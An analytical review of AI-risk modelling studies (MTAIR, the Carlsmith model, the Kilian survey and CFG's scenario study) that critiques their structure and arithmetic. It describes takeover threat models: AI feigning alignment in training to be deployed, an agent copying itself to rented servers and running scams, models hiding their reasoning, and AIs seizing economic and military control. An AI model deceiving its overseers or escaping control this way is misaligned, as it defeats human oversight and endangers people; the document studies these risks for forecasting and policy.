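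This kind of double counting is a serious risk for any map built from a literature review, because writers often describe overlapping problems in different words. MTAIR handles some cases by drawing an arrow between the overlapping problems. For example, an AI that behaves well in training only so that people will deploy it is already seeking some influence, so the map connects that kind of deception to influence-seeking. Software can then do the calculation correctly if someone has noticed the overlap and supplied the conditional probabilities. That takes a lot of judgement, since a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no inputs can need 2⁵ = 32 separate probabilities.

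### What MTAIR completed

The MTAIR team planned to ask experts for these probabilities and let users replace them with their own. The software would then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every variable and records how often each outcome occurs. This could estimate the chance that AGI arrives by a certain year, or that a particular safety approach prevents a catastrophe.

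The team produced the qualitative map and an initial software version that could accept probabilities, but filling them in proved harder. Experts can't give comparable estimates if they mean different things by the same term, so the team first designed a card-sorting exercise in which an expert groups terms and explains why. The forum series describes this exercise, which the team had tried only internally at that point.

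*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, from the same project, presents a later and much smaller model that does include numerical estimates. It covers one argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk into six propositions. The first is that people will be able to build AI that can plan and act strategically, and the last is that a takeover by such systems would be an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is the product of the six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's estimates come to about 5%. Open Philanthropy, a funder, asked other researchers to review the argument, and their estimates vary very widely, with a median of 9.15%.

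The model shows no result for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six steps. They objected to the structure, and users can't express that objection by moving a slider. Participants in a later workshop had similar complaints. One step involves AI causing about a trillion dollars of damage before it takes over, which fits poorly with a quiet takeover by manipulation or entirely legal means. Several participants also wanted to split the proposition about alignment into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

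An argument's structure can affect the result even when people agree on the numbers. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe depends on several things all happening, while Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, thinks survival depends on several things all going right. As an invented example, suppose catastrophe needs two steps, and we are unsure whether each has a probability of 10% or 90%. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The average is 25%, the same as if each step were 50% likely, but the median is only 9%. If survival needs the two steps instead, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%, although the average risk is 75%.

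In both versions, greater uncertainty about the inputs changes the median but not the average. Similarly, when the makers of the Carlsmith model spread each of Carlsmith's estimates over a wider range, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average barely changed. They rightly call the apparent gain in safety an illusion, because decisions should depend on the average.

The average has a weakness of its own. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

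E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the average and the covariance, cov, is positive if x tends to be high when y is. In the example, if the two steps are either both 10% or both 90%, the average risk rises from 25% to 41%. The Carlsmith model sets all such covariances to zero, though its makers say that they probably aren't zero. People who are pessimistic about one of the six propositions may well be pessimistic about others.

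### Mapping the technical route

Only part of MTAIR's map covers the route to AGI. Other researchers have tried to map that route in detail, beginning with a workshop in 2009. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the 13 experts at the workshop could agree on very little and tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research. The organisers wanted a roadmap but ended up with seven milestones, such as reading comprehension and the ability to do ordinary human jobs. They placed these on a grid of cognitive development, with no agreed path between them.

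Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed scenario network mapping, in which about 20 people meet for several days and build clusters of scenarios joined by causal arrows. Each scenario is also part of a larger one and divides into smaller ones, much like MTAIR's modules. They also considered fuzzy cognitive maps, which weight each arrow so that a computer can calculate how a change spreads. These techniques would supply the arrows that the 2009 map lacked, but experts could still favor paths that run through their own fields. Consulting more widely might help with that, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggested using online platforms, which can gather the views of hundreds of experts. They called for such a map but didn't include one in their paper.

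Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, start where the older maps end. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. By AGI they mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. For ASI, they have in mind a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. They describe four pathways from one to the other:

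- scaling up computing power, data and models
- a shift to new kinds of algorithm
- large groups of AIs that together can do far more than any member
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research

The pathways can run at the same time, and progress on one can help another, so their probabilities should not be forced to add up to 100%. The summary table lists the main uncertainty about each pathway but gives no probabilities.

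They also list seven possible bottlenecks, and how serious each one is depends on the pathway. The cost of chips and energy could be a major obstacle if progress depends on scale alone, but only a minor one if progress comes mostly from better algorithms. AI trained on human ideas may be bad at forming new concepts. That could keep a single system near human level, though a large group of systems could still go far beyond it.

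One bottleneck is the growing difficulty of research. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI could do the research, more computing power would supply more researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms multiply effective computing power by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes log 18 / log 10 ≈ 1.3 years. They describe this as running 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost, but concede that the growth in spending should then be left out. Without it, the yearly factor is 4.5 and the increase takes about 1.9 years. Either figure supports their view that this bottleneck may be minor, at least for the thinking part of research, though experiments in the physical world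 would not get faster.

Recursive improvement is awkward to draw on MTAIR's map, which is a directed acyclic graph, a network in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, so the arrows would form a loop. A modeller has to either give each period its own boxes, so that AI in one year affects research in that year, which affects AI in the next, or put the whole process into an equation inside a single box, where readers of the map can't see it.

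*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes the literature as converging on the four pathways and cites Genewein and colleagues in support. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, since authors who borrow a list will naturally agree with it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) instead arranges its critical pathways by company, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This makes it easier to see whose decisions matter, but one company can follow all four of DeepMind's pathways at once, and if a company changed strategy, its part of the map would become obsolete.

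### Missing boxes and upkeep

If a causal map is missing a box, the software still produces a total, so the omission is harder to notice than a bad estimate. The MTAIR team acknowledged that its map omits any way for humanity to recover from a temporary loss of control, which probably makes the risk look too high. The team also noted that the map leaves out worlds in which some AGIs are aligned and others are not, which could bias the result in either direction. Adding a box for "something else" doesn't help much, because nobody can say which arrows should lead to it.

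Narrower maps are easier to fill in. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* applies a similar approach to cybercrime, dividing it into representative scenarios and estimating how often attackers attempt each one, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm would result. In a made-up example, 100 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and $2 million of damage per successful attack would give an expected loss of $10 million a year. Analysts can check such a figure against past attacks, which isn't possible for MTAIR's outcomes.

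Maps of a fast-moving field also go out of date. By 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought progress had arguably put more than half of the 2009 map in question, though they warned against reading this as a measure of how close human-level AI was. MTAIR's summary report appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Updating a causal map takes more work than updating a list, because a change to one box can affect the estimates for every box after it. The MTAIR team built its map by hand, and *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a later attempt to have software do more of that work.

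The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, has an AI Transition Model that sorts entries into root factors, parameters, scenarios and outcomes, so a reader can trace a path from a broad cause to an outcome. Language models wrote much of the site, which makes it easy to cover many topics and update pages. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any causal link, including a false one. Marking which links a human expert has checked would help readers decide how far to trust the map.

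## The Kilian survey: mapping AI risk from millions of combinations

The MTAIR team found it hard to collect expert estimates of how each box on its map affects the others. Kyle Kilian, then a graduate student, set experts an easier task. Participants in Kilian's survey considered the features of an AI future one at a time and rated how likely each was and how it would affect safety and security. Software then combined the ratings. Kilian posted a call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, on the forum LessWrong in April 2022. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) reported the results that November in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. All three gave their affiliation as the National Intelligence University, which teaches staff of US intelligence agencies.

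The survey began as a master's thesis project. An early version, *Scenario Mapping*, presents general morphological analysis as new to the study of AI risk. The aim was to explore the range of possible futures and find unusual combinations, and Kilian repeatedly told participants that the survey was not a forecast.

### Fourteen parameters and 15 million combinations

Kilian calls the parameters "dimensions" and their values "conditions". Six parameters concern the technology, three concern competition and risk, and five concern control, including who develops advanced AI and where.

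An early call for participants listed 13 parameters with 43 values in total. If each parameter has three or four values, then nine have three and the other four have four, which gives 3⁹ × 4⁴ = 5,038,848 combinations. The 43 values form 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 pairs. Excluding the 51 pairs that fall within a single parameter leaves 852 to judge.

The published model has one more parameter. Kilian and colleagues report 14 parameters, 47 values and 15,116,544 combinations, but their table of ratings lists only 46 values. The reported number of combinations also matches 46 values, since 3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544, while 47 values would give 20,155,392. With 46 values there are 981 pairs to judge. The extra parameter tripled the number of combinations but added only 129 of these pairs.

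### Who answered, and what they were asked

Kilian and colleagues approached universities, AI companies with safety teams, machine learning researchers, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence. They also recruited on AI alignment forums and through conferences on existential risk. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They think fewer people answered the impact questions because they required more speculation and value judgement.

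The paper's abstract calls the respondents domain experts, but some reported only basic knowledge of the subject, and Kilian and colleagues describe those respondents' ratings as somewhat haphazard. Because people chose whether to take part, the averages may not represent AI researchers in general. For example, people who read alignment forums probably worry about alignment more than most of their colleagues.

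Small differences between the averages mean little. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the standard error would be about 3 points for an average of 79 ratings and 4 points for an average of 42.

Respondents chose from five answers, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The likelihood form, *Instructions*, defines these answers in two ways. Near the top, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, but just above the questions it means 0–10%. Someone who thought an outcome had a 15% chance could have ticked either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". Respondents were also instructed to assume that AI can reach "radically transformative abilities this century", then rated how likely AI is to remain about as capable as it was in 2022. A low rating for that outcome may partly reflect the instruction.

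The survey's wording also changed between versions. One survey page, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, offers "20–50 years" as the middle option for when advanced AI will arrive, while the later form offers "20–40 years". The paper uses the later categories and does not break down its totals by version.

In a comment under *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said it was a first attempt. One forum reader objected that a fast takeoff that people see coming would look very different from one that surprises them. Kilian agreed, but an earlier draft with about six takeoff options had too many to rank, so "fast" had to cover both cases. Kilian also decided not to ask about likelihood in any future version, because the question made people think of probabilities, which would need more precise wording.

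### The ratings

The table shows each parameter's values and which of them had the highest average ratings out of 100. The paper's "impact" scale runs from greatly improving security to greatly worsening it, so "most harmful" here means the highest impact rating.

| Parameter | Values | Most likely | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | low, moderate, AI ecology, AGI | AI ecology (66) | AGI (74) |
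| Takeoff | slow, moderate uncontrolled, moderate competitive, fast | both moderate values (55) | fast (88) |
| Diffusion | decentralized, multipolar, centralized | multipolar (66) | centralized (75) |
| Timeline | under 20 years, 20–40, over 40 | 20–40 years (66) | under 20 years (78) |
| Accelerant | compute overhang, new insight, embodiment or new data | new insight (71) | compute overhang (71) |
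| Paradigm | current, new, hybrid | hybrid (72) | current (76) |
| Race dynamics | cooperation, isolation, monopolization, arms race | arms race (67) | arms race (86) |
| Main risk | misuse, failures, structural | failures (74) | misuse (71) |
| Technical risk | goal misalignment, power-seeking, inner misalignment | goal misalignment (74) | power-seeking (84) |
| Safety techniques | current ones scale, new ones needed, custom for each system | new ones needed (69) | custom (76) |
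| Developer | coalition of states, country, institution, individual | institution (70) | institution (77) |
| Region | US or western Europe, Asia-Pacific, Africa or Latin America | US or western Europe (78) | Asia-Pacific (66) |
| International governance | weak, moderate, strong | moderate (49) | weak (73) |
| Corporate governance | weaker, moderately stronger, strong | moderately stronger (54) | weaker (79) |

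An "AI ecology" is a network of many interacting systems that together reach or exceed human level. "Multipolar" means that leading companies in several countries remain roughly equal. A "compute overhang" occurs when a new method suddenly gets much more out of existing computers. "Inner misalignment" means that a system trained for one goal has learned to pursue another. "Institution" covers companies, non-profits and universities.

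For 12 of the 14 parameters, respondents rated one value most likely and a different value most harmful. For the other two, they rated the same value highest on both, an arms race in one case and development by an institution in the other. A planner who prepared only for the most likely value of each parameter would therefore miss most of the values that respondents considered most harmful.

A low impact rating means a good effect, not a small one, so the paper's label "low impact" for some scenarios is misleading. International cooperation, for example, has an impact rating of 13, although it could change the future a great deal. An average near the middle could mean either that respondents expected little effect or that they disagreed about whether the effect would be good or bad.

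The paper distinguishes four classes of risk:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation
- accidents, meaning unintended failures of the system or its developers
- agential risks, from AI systems that pursue goals of their own
- structural risks, from the way AI changes the society or institutions around it

Structural risks can arise even when every system works as intended. For example, AI in military command systems could make governments less confident in nuclear deterrence. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) later examined these risks in more detail.

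The survey has only three options for the main risk, and the worksheet version of *AI Alternative Futures* groups agential risks with accidents. "Failures" ranked as the most likely main risk, but respondents may have been thinking of faulty software, power-seeking AI or both.

Kilian and colleagues also report a decline in the belief that a single group will develop advanced AI or that takeoff will be fast. But one survey can't show a change over time, and the earlier surveys and literature they compare it with used different questions and different people.

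### From ratings to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues gave each pair of values the average of the two values' ratings. For example, AGI has a likelihood rating of 51 and a competitive takeoff has 55, so the pair gets 53. In an ordinary morphological analysis, a small group would instead judge whether the two values in each pair can coexist.

If the ratings are probabilities, this breaks the conjunction rule, because the pair can't be more likely than AGI alone, which is rated at 51%. If the two were independent, the pair's probability would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 28%. Given only these ratings, it could be anywhere from 6% to 51%, depending on how much one affects the likelihood of the other.

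Averaging also gives contradictory combinations scores well above zero. "Low capability" means AI barely improves on the systems of 2022, and "fast takeoff" means it goes from human level to superintelligence within days. These cannot both happen, yet their likelihoods average 36.

The cross-consistency assessment should have removed inconsistent pairs such as low capability with fast takeoff, which alone accounts for 944,784 of the 15 million combinations, or one-sixteenth. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 values can form only 981 pairs across different parameters. The additional pairs probably come from an extra question on the forms about three speculative routes to superintelligence, such as the internet becoming intelligent. Pairing those three values with the other 46 would bring the total to 981 + 3 ×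 46 = 1,119, and labels such as "ASI 2" in the paper's network analysis suggest that Kilian and colleagues kept them. If so, the assessment removed almost nothing except pairs from the same parameter.

The next step used k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that sorts data points into groups with similar numbers. The user chooses how many groups to make, and Kilian and colleagues chose four. They then assigned the values to the groups and wrote a scenario for each:

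- **Balancing Act:** Countries turn inward, AI remains weak, and cyberattacks are the main danger. Advanced AI takes more than 40 years.
- **Accelerating Change:** Technology giants gain power at the expense of governments, and AI changes society faster than institutions can adapt. Advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** General abilities emerge from networks of interacting AI agents, also in 20 to 40 years. The main danger is that the networks pursue the wrong goals and nobody can control them.
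- **Emergence:** An arms race leads to a fast takeoff in a single company or government programme outside the West, in less than 20 years.

Two possibilities can have similar ratings without belonging in the same future. "Over 40 years" has a likelihood of 43 and an impact of 34, and "current safety techniques scale" has 42 and 34. A program that uses only these numbers treats the two as almost identical, although neither is a reason to expect the other. The stories' coherence comes from how the writers put them together.

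The averages also make a detailed scenario look far too likely. Five of the values in Emergence are a fast takeoff (45), centralized diffusion (38), a timeline under 20 years (42), an arms race (67) and development in the Asia-Pacific region (54). Their average is 49. If they were unrelated and the ratings were probabilities, the chance of all five would be

0.45 × 0.38 × 0.42 × 0.67 × 0.54 = 2.6%.

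The true figure could be higher, because an arms race might make some of the others more likely, but it could not exceed 38%. The paper calls the scenario "somewhat unlikely", which on one of the survey's scales means 20–40%.

### Rating one value at a time

Respondents rated four answers to the question of who will be first to develop advanced AI. Only one answer can be true, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. The average ratings add up to 199: 70 for an institution, 60 for a country, 38 for a coalition and 31 for an individual. The average ratings for the three timelines add up to 151. Scaling these down to 100 would turn the 66 for "20–40 years" into 44%, but respondents might not have given that figure if asked to divide 100% between the options.

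Some participants objected that the values overlapped or depended on one another. Kilian and colleagues reply that the exercise was a ranking, and that they told people to rate each value independently because they would study the connections separately. This is a fair defence of the ratings as a rough ordering, but it doesn't justify reading them as probabilities, as the paper does when it gives the 20–40 year timeline "almost 70 percent probability".

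To study the connections between parameters, Kilian and colleagues averaged each person's ratings within each parameter and then correlated the averages. But someone who rates a fast takeoff at 90 and a slow one at 10 has the same average as someone who rates them the other way round. The correlations, some above 0.99, therefore can't show whether people who expect a fast takeoff also expect an arms race.

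The Kilian survey also found two communities in the network of connections between individual values. One includes fast takeoff, short timelines, an arms race and weak governance, and the other includes cooperation, strong governance and long timelines. This split almost exactly follows the impact ratings. Among the values with published ratings, those in the first community are rated at least 53 and those in the second at most 56. The algorithm may therefore have done little more than separate unfavorable conditions from favorable ones, rather than identify two natural families of futures.

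The survey could have asked directly about connections between values, for example how likely weak governance would be in an arms race. The 981 pairs would be too many for one person, but 79 people answering 25 questions each could have covered every pair twice. Kilian hoped to hold a workshop where experts would discuss how the values in each pair affect each other. *AI Alternative Futures* notes that six months was a short time for such a project.

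### Conflicts between three values

Kilian's parameters also allow a conflict that no check of pairs would catch, between a fast takeoff, multipolar diffusion and an arms race. Any two of them can go together:

- A takeoff within days could leave several companies level if they shared their systems.
- A takeoff within days could end an arms race with one winner.
- Rivals in an arms race could stay level if progress were gradual.

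A very fast takeoff, an arms race and several companies with equally advanced AI hardly make sense together. The first company to reach human-level AI would be far ahead within days, and in an arms race it wouldn't share its system. The others could keep up only if they made the same breakthrough at almost the same moment.

This three-way conflict affects one in every 48 combinations (4 × 3 × 4), or 314,928 in all. A quarter of these also contain low capability, and a pairwise check should reject them because low capability conflicts with a fast takeoff. The other 236,196 would stay on the map unless they contained a different incompatible pair. Checking every group of three values would catch the three-way conflict, but there are 12,856 such groups. At a minute each, they would take more than 200 hours to check, compared with about 16 hours for the 981 pairs. It is more practical to check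 pairs first, then look for three-way conflicts only in the combinations chosen for stories.

### Compared with a four-box matrix

Kilian and colleagues started with 15 million combinations and ended up with four scenarios, the same number as a two-axis matrix, but their scenarios differ in ways that a matrix would miss. If the axes were speed of progress and concentration of control, Balancing Act and Emergence would go in opposite corners. Accelerating Change and Shadow Intelligent Networks would be hard to separate, because both have several leading companies and the same timeline, even though their dangers differ. Limiting the power of technology giants might help in Accelerating Change but would do little in Shadow Intelligent Networks, where the danger comes from a network of agents that nobody controls.

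Kilian and colleagues modelled the network scenario on work by the AI researcher Eric Drexler, and an AI ecology was already on their list of values, so the scenario did not come from the clustering. The survey asked respondents about an AI ecology, which a study using a matrix with only two axes might not have done. They rated it more likely than AGI (66 against 51) and much less harmful (32 against 74), which is evidence that they took the idea seriously.

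Combining the listed parameters can also produce scenarios that writers would not normally consider. In Accelerating Change, for example, safety standards improve despite geopolitical tension, and the breakthrough comes from giving AI a real or simulated body. Such combinations are useful prompts for planners, even if the ratings are weak evidence of how likely they are.

### The ratings in late 2026

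The respondents were right to give low capability a low rating, 27. AI has improved far more than marginally since 2022, as the METR measurements on GLOBAÏA's site show. This rules out the 3,779,136 combinations that include low capability, a quarter of the total. It also rules out Balancing Act as written, because that scenario depends on weak AI. Such a map can be updated simply by removing values that events have ruled out.

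An arms race, rated 67, is harder to assess because its definition combines several developments: governments treat AI as a strategic asset, compete for dominance, take control of research and use leading companies for military power. Some of this has happened. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) describes proposed Chinese export controls on 23 AI technologies. But private companies still develop the leading American models, so whether the rating looks accurate depends on how many parts of the definition must come true.

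A later survey of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives some support to the high impact rating for an arms race. The experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities and weaponization.

Corporate governance has not followed the pattern in the network analysis, which groups an arms race with falling safety standards. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Rivalry between countries and shared safety commitments among companies can evidently develop together, though it is too early to know how strict the audits will be.

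## Advanced AI: Possible Futures: from 512 combinations to five stories

Kilian and colleagues used software to group the features that experts had rated. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, also began with a table of parameters, but its own researchers chose which futures to keep. Its study, published in July 2025, consists of five stories with two endings each, most of which finish between 2028 and 2032. CFG wrote them so that policymakers could test a planned law or investment against several futures. It also published enough of its working for readers to see how it ruled out combinations and to repeat some of the arithmetic.

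### Nine yes-or-no parameters

CFG reports starting with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, though it lists only 22. It kept nine as "core" parameters and set aside ten as "upstream" causes and three as "downstream" effects. A global recession, for example, is upstream because it would matter mainly by reducing funding for AI developers. Job losses are downstream because they depend largely on how much AI can do without human help.

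Each core parameter has two values, yes and no, and a threshold between them:

| Core parameter | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps from low- and average-paid jobs, and is about human level on all relevant tests of agents |
| Automated AI R&D | AI can make the whole of AI research and development at least three times faster, even if nobody uses it that way |
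| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools can prevent misuse that kills over 1 million people, costs over $100 billion or shifts elections by over 3% |
| Scalable alignment | A known method robustly gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
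| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development |

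FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The threshold for open-weight models is almost 50 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

These definitions are far more precise than those in Kilian's survey, where respondents had to decide what some of the options meant. But under them, a lead of one week and a lead of eleven months both count as narrow. The parameters also have no dates, so a treaty signed in 2031 makes the last answer "yes", even after years without one.

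CFG wanted the core parameters to be as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something new, but they are not very independent. For example, CFG included guardrails partly because a disaster caused by misuse could make an arms race or a treaty more likely. The parameters it set aside also affect the plots. A shortage of training data causes one scenario, and a Chinese attack on Taiwan determines the outcome of another.

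### Four exclusion rules

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG looked for problems in pairs and triplets of values, and removed the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Including triplets was an improvement on checking pairs alone. But nine such parameters have 144 pairs and 672 triplets, so checking all 512 full combinations would have been less work.

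The methodology page describes four exclusions:

| Excluded combination | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| No automated R&D, no scalable alignment | 384 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | 336 |
| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | 252 |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated R&D | 210 |

The rules act on separate groups of parameters, so the total is the product of the number of combinations left in each group. No rule applies to useful agents, so both values remain. The rules allow five of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry, seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, and three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails. That makes 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210, or 41% of the original 512.

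CFG excludes futures with neither automated R&D nor scalable alignment because alignment matters less if AI stays weak. That is a good reason to ignore the alignment parameter in all futures without automated R&D, which would also leave 210 cases. Oddly, CFG's rule instead keeps only the weak-AI futures in which somebody has solved alignment. Applied literally, it would exclude CFG's own Plateau scenario, in which AI never automates research and agents keep learning to cheat on their training tasks.

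The exclusion involving a front-runner is consistent with the definitions in the table, since an American developer a year ahead of everyone cannot also be less than a year ahead of China. But CFG's explanation of the rule defines a narrow lead as at least one year, the reverse of its own parameter. The rule also doesn't account for a Chinese front-runner. If a Chinese company were a year ahead, the top American developer would be behind, and therefore less than a year ahead.

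CFG considers it plausible that powerful open-weight models could be freely available without large-scale misuse, but it left that case out because misuse matters more for policy and it had to keep the number of scenarios manageable. However, the values it gives for this exclusion remove open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, which are the misuse cases it wanted to keep. Correcting this error still leaves 210 combinations.

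Excluding a possible future as irrelevant is risky when its relevance depends on the decision being made. For example, a government considering a ban on open-weight models needs to know what it would lose if those models turned out to be safe. The published stories partly fill this gap. Freely available models do more good than harm in two of the ten endings, though neither ending clearly involves a model above the threshold.

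The last exclusion assumes that governments would not start an AI arms race until AI was greatly accelerating its own development, but they might start one earlier if they feared that this acceleration was coming soon. In CFG's Arms Race story, both governments launch large projects in 2026 after an advance in hacking, and research accelerates dramatically only later, so the story seems to pass through a combination that the paper excludes.

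The four rules leave 84 combinations in which AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do five-step office tasks. A fifth rule removing these would have been easier to defend and would have reduced the total to 126.

### From 210 combinations to ten narratives

CFG made the largest cut through discussion, reducing 210 combinations to ten narratives. The team looked for states of the world it considered essential, then asked whether changing another parameter would alter the story enough to matter for policy. One essential state was rivalry between the United States and China, with automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no treaty. The four rules allow 12 combinations with those values, which differ in useful agents, alignment, open-weight models and guardrails. CFG treated variations that did not change the basic story as details to use elsewhere.

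Some such cut was necessary because 210 stories would be too many to read, but readers can't check this one as they can check the exclusions. CFG does not list the combinations behind each narrative, and its page has only the placeholder "(parameters = …)" in place of the values for the rivalry example. Starting from 512 combinations therefore doesn't show that the ten narratives cover the range well. The researchers acknowledge that they lost some variations and that people judge plausibility and relevance differently.

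CFG hoped outside experts would catch its team's blind spots. It says it consulted 20 people from universities, civil society and government, and its appendix names 18, including three of CFG's own senior fellows. It excluded people working in industry to avoid commercial influence. The experts saw a draft in September 2024 and took part in feedback sessions that November, and some sent comments until April 2025. CFG compares this to the Delphi method, in which experts usually give anonymous answers over several rounds, but its experts commented on drafts and debated them online, and did not rate the 512 combinations.

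CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the published scenario has an ending for each. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open-weight models, CFG also revised an ending of its Take-off scenario to include more developers in more countries, but too late for structured feedback from the experts.

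### The five scenarios and their endings

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells the stories year by year, with invented companies such as FrontierAI.

In **Plateau**, developers run out of good training data, agents remain unreliable and investors lose interest. FrontierAI makes one last attempt in 2027 with a huge training run. In A Bright Winter, the run disappoints and share prices crash, but cheap and useful AI spreads, and society has time to adapt. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and a rival soon matches the new system and releases the weights. Hackers strip out the safeguards and overwhelm businesses and local governments with cyberattacks.

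In **Big AI**, a handful of American companies control capable agents that still need human supervision. The scenario has two endings, and Washington restricts open-weight models in both. In The Agent Economy, Europe has a competitive developer of its own, so customers can switch providers. In Silicon Blackmail, customers can't switch, and American companies use the threat of leaving Europe to weaken its laws.

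In **Diplomacy**, an accident in late 2027 frightens governments into cooperating. An AI agent called Nova, told to make money quickly, copies itself to rented servers and earns about $140,000 through scams before anyone stops it. The United States and China later agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models. If researchers then find a way to detect deception in AI, the result is Licensed Utopia, in which dozens of countries sign a treaty that lets licensed companies build advanced systems and taxes them at 25%. In Unstable Pause, new models stop reasoning in readable text, alignment research stalls and the two governments begin to loosen the pause.

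In **Arms Race**, the United States and China run secret state-backed projects. China steals American models in 2027, falls behind again and proposes a pause, which the United States rejects because neither side could verify it. China then either invades Taiwan, which starts a largely automated war (Hot War), or blockades it. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and then to an uneasy truce with international inspectors (Multipolar World).

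In **Take-off**, AI takes over its own development. By the end of 2028, companies have almost fully automated their research, and by 2030 AI is running entire organisations. If the systems broadly support human welfare, the result is The Cognitive Revolution, with abundance and a deliberate pause to decide what to do with it. If they have only pretended to support it, the result is Loss of Control, in which they gain control of the economy and the military and then build a successor that serves a compromise between their different goals. By 2196, 220 million people are left, living in comfort but confined.

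Policymakers can influence some forks more than others. A European government could strengthen its defences against cyberattacks or help build a competitive AI company, but it has little influence over whether China chooses a blockade or an invasion, or whether a training run succeeds. It can still use the pairs of endings to check whether a policy depends on one lucky outcome.

### Two axes, and no likelihoods

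CFG chose morphological analysis because it can handle more than two dimensions, but it presents the results on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced AI*, the version of the study with the full stories, that the axes are "not precisely defined" and the positions approximate. The diagram is a helpful index, but it doesn't show whether governments cooperate, which is the difference between Diplomacy and Arms Race. The concentration axis is also ambiguous, because Big AI has one dominant country and five dominant companies and could go near either end.

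CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and look at the decisions leading to it. That is reasonable for a study meant to help people prepare, but policymakers with limited budgets will still need probabilities from another source to decide how much to spend on each danger.

CFG's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, is less restrained and presents the major change in every scenario as a finding. The scenarios can't establish that, because CFG discarded combinations it considered irrelevant to policy, and a future in which little happens would be an obvious one to discard. Its better argument, which doesn't depend on the scenarios, is that existing AI is already changing work and education. For example, CFG describes the language-learning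 company Duolingo requiring teams to show that AI can't do a job before they hire a person.

### Projections of computing power and research ability

CFG added two sets of numbers to make the scenarios easier to compare. One is the computing power used in each year's largest training run. It starts from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2024, the estimate for xAI's Grok 3, and multiplies that figure each year by a growth factor, which itself shrinks over time:

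| Scenario | Initial yearly growth | Growth factor multiplied each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 |

For Take-off, if the slowdown begins in the second year, the yearly factors are 3.5, 3.15, 2.835 and 2.55. The largest run of 2028 then uses

4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5 × 3.15 × 2.835 × 2.55 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

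The same calculation for Plateau gives 2.1 × 10²⁷, about a seventeenth as much. Its growth factor falls below 1 in the fourth year, so the largest run in 2028 is smaller than the largest in 2027, which is consistent with a story about an investment slump.

The Take-off projection is lower than the figure in its story, where the leading models of summer 2028 have used more than 10²⁹ FLOP. Even growth of 3.5 times a year with no slowdown would give only 6.9 × 10²⁸ by the end of that year. The story's baseline assumptions have computing power growing more than fivefold a year, which would be enough. Part of the gap may come from what each figure counts, since the story includes a great deal of training after the initial run. CFG took its upper limits partly from AI 2027, a single detailed scenario, and two people from that project were among the experts. Any similarity between the two studies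 is therefore weak evidence for either.

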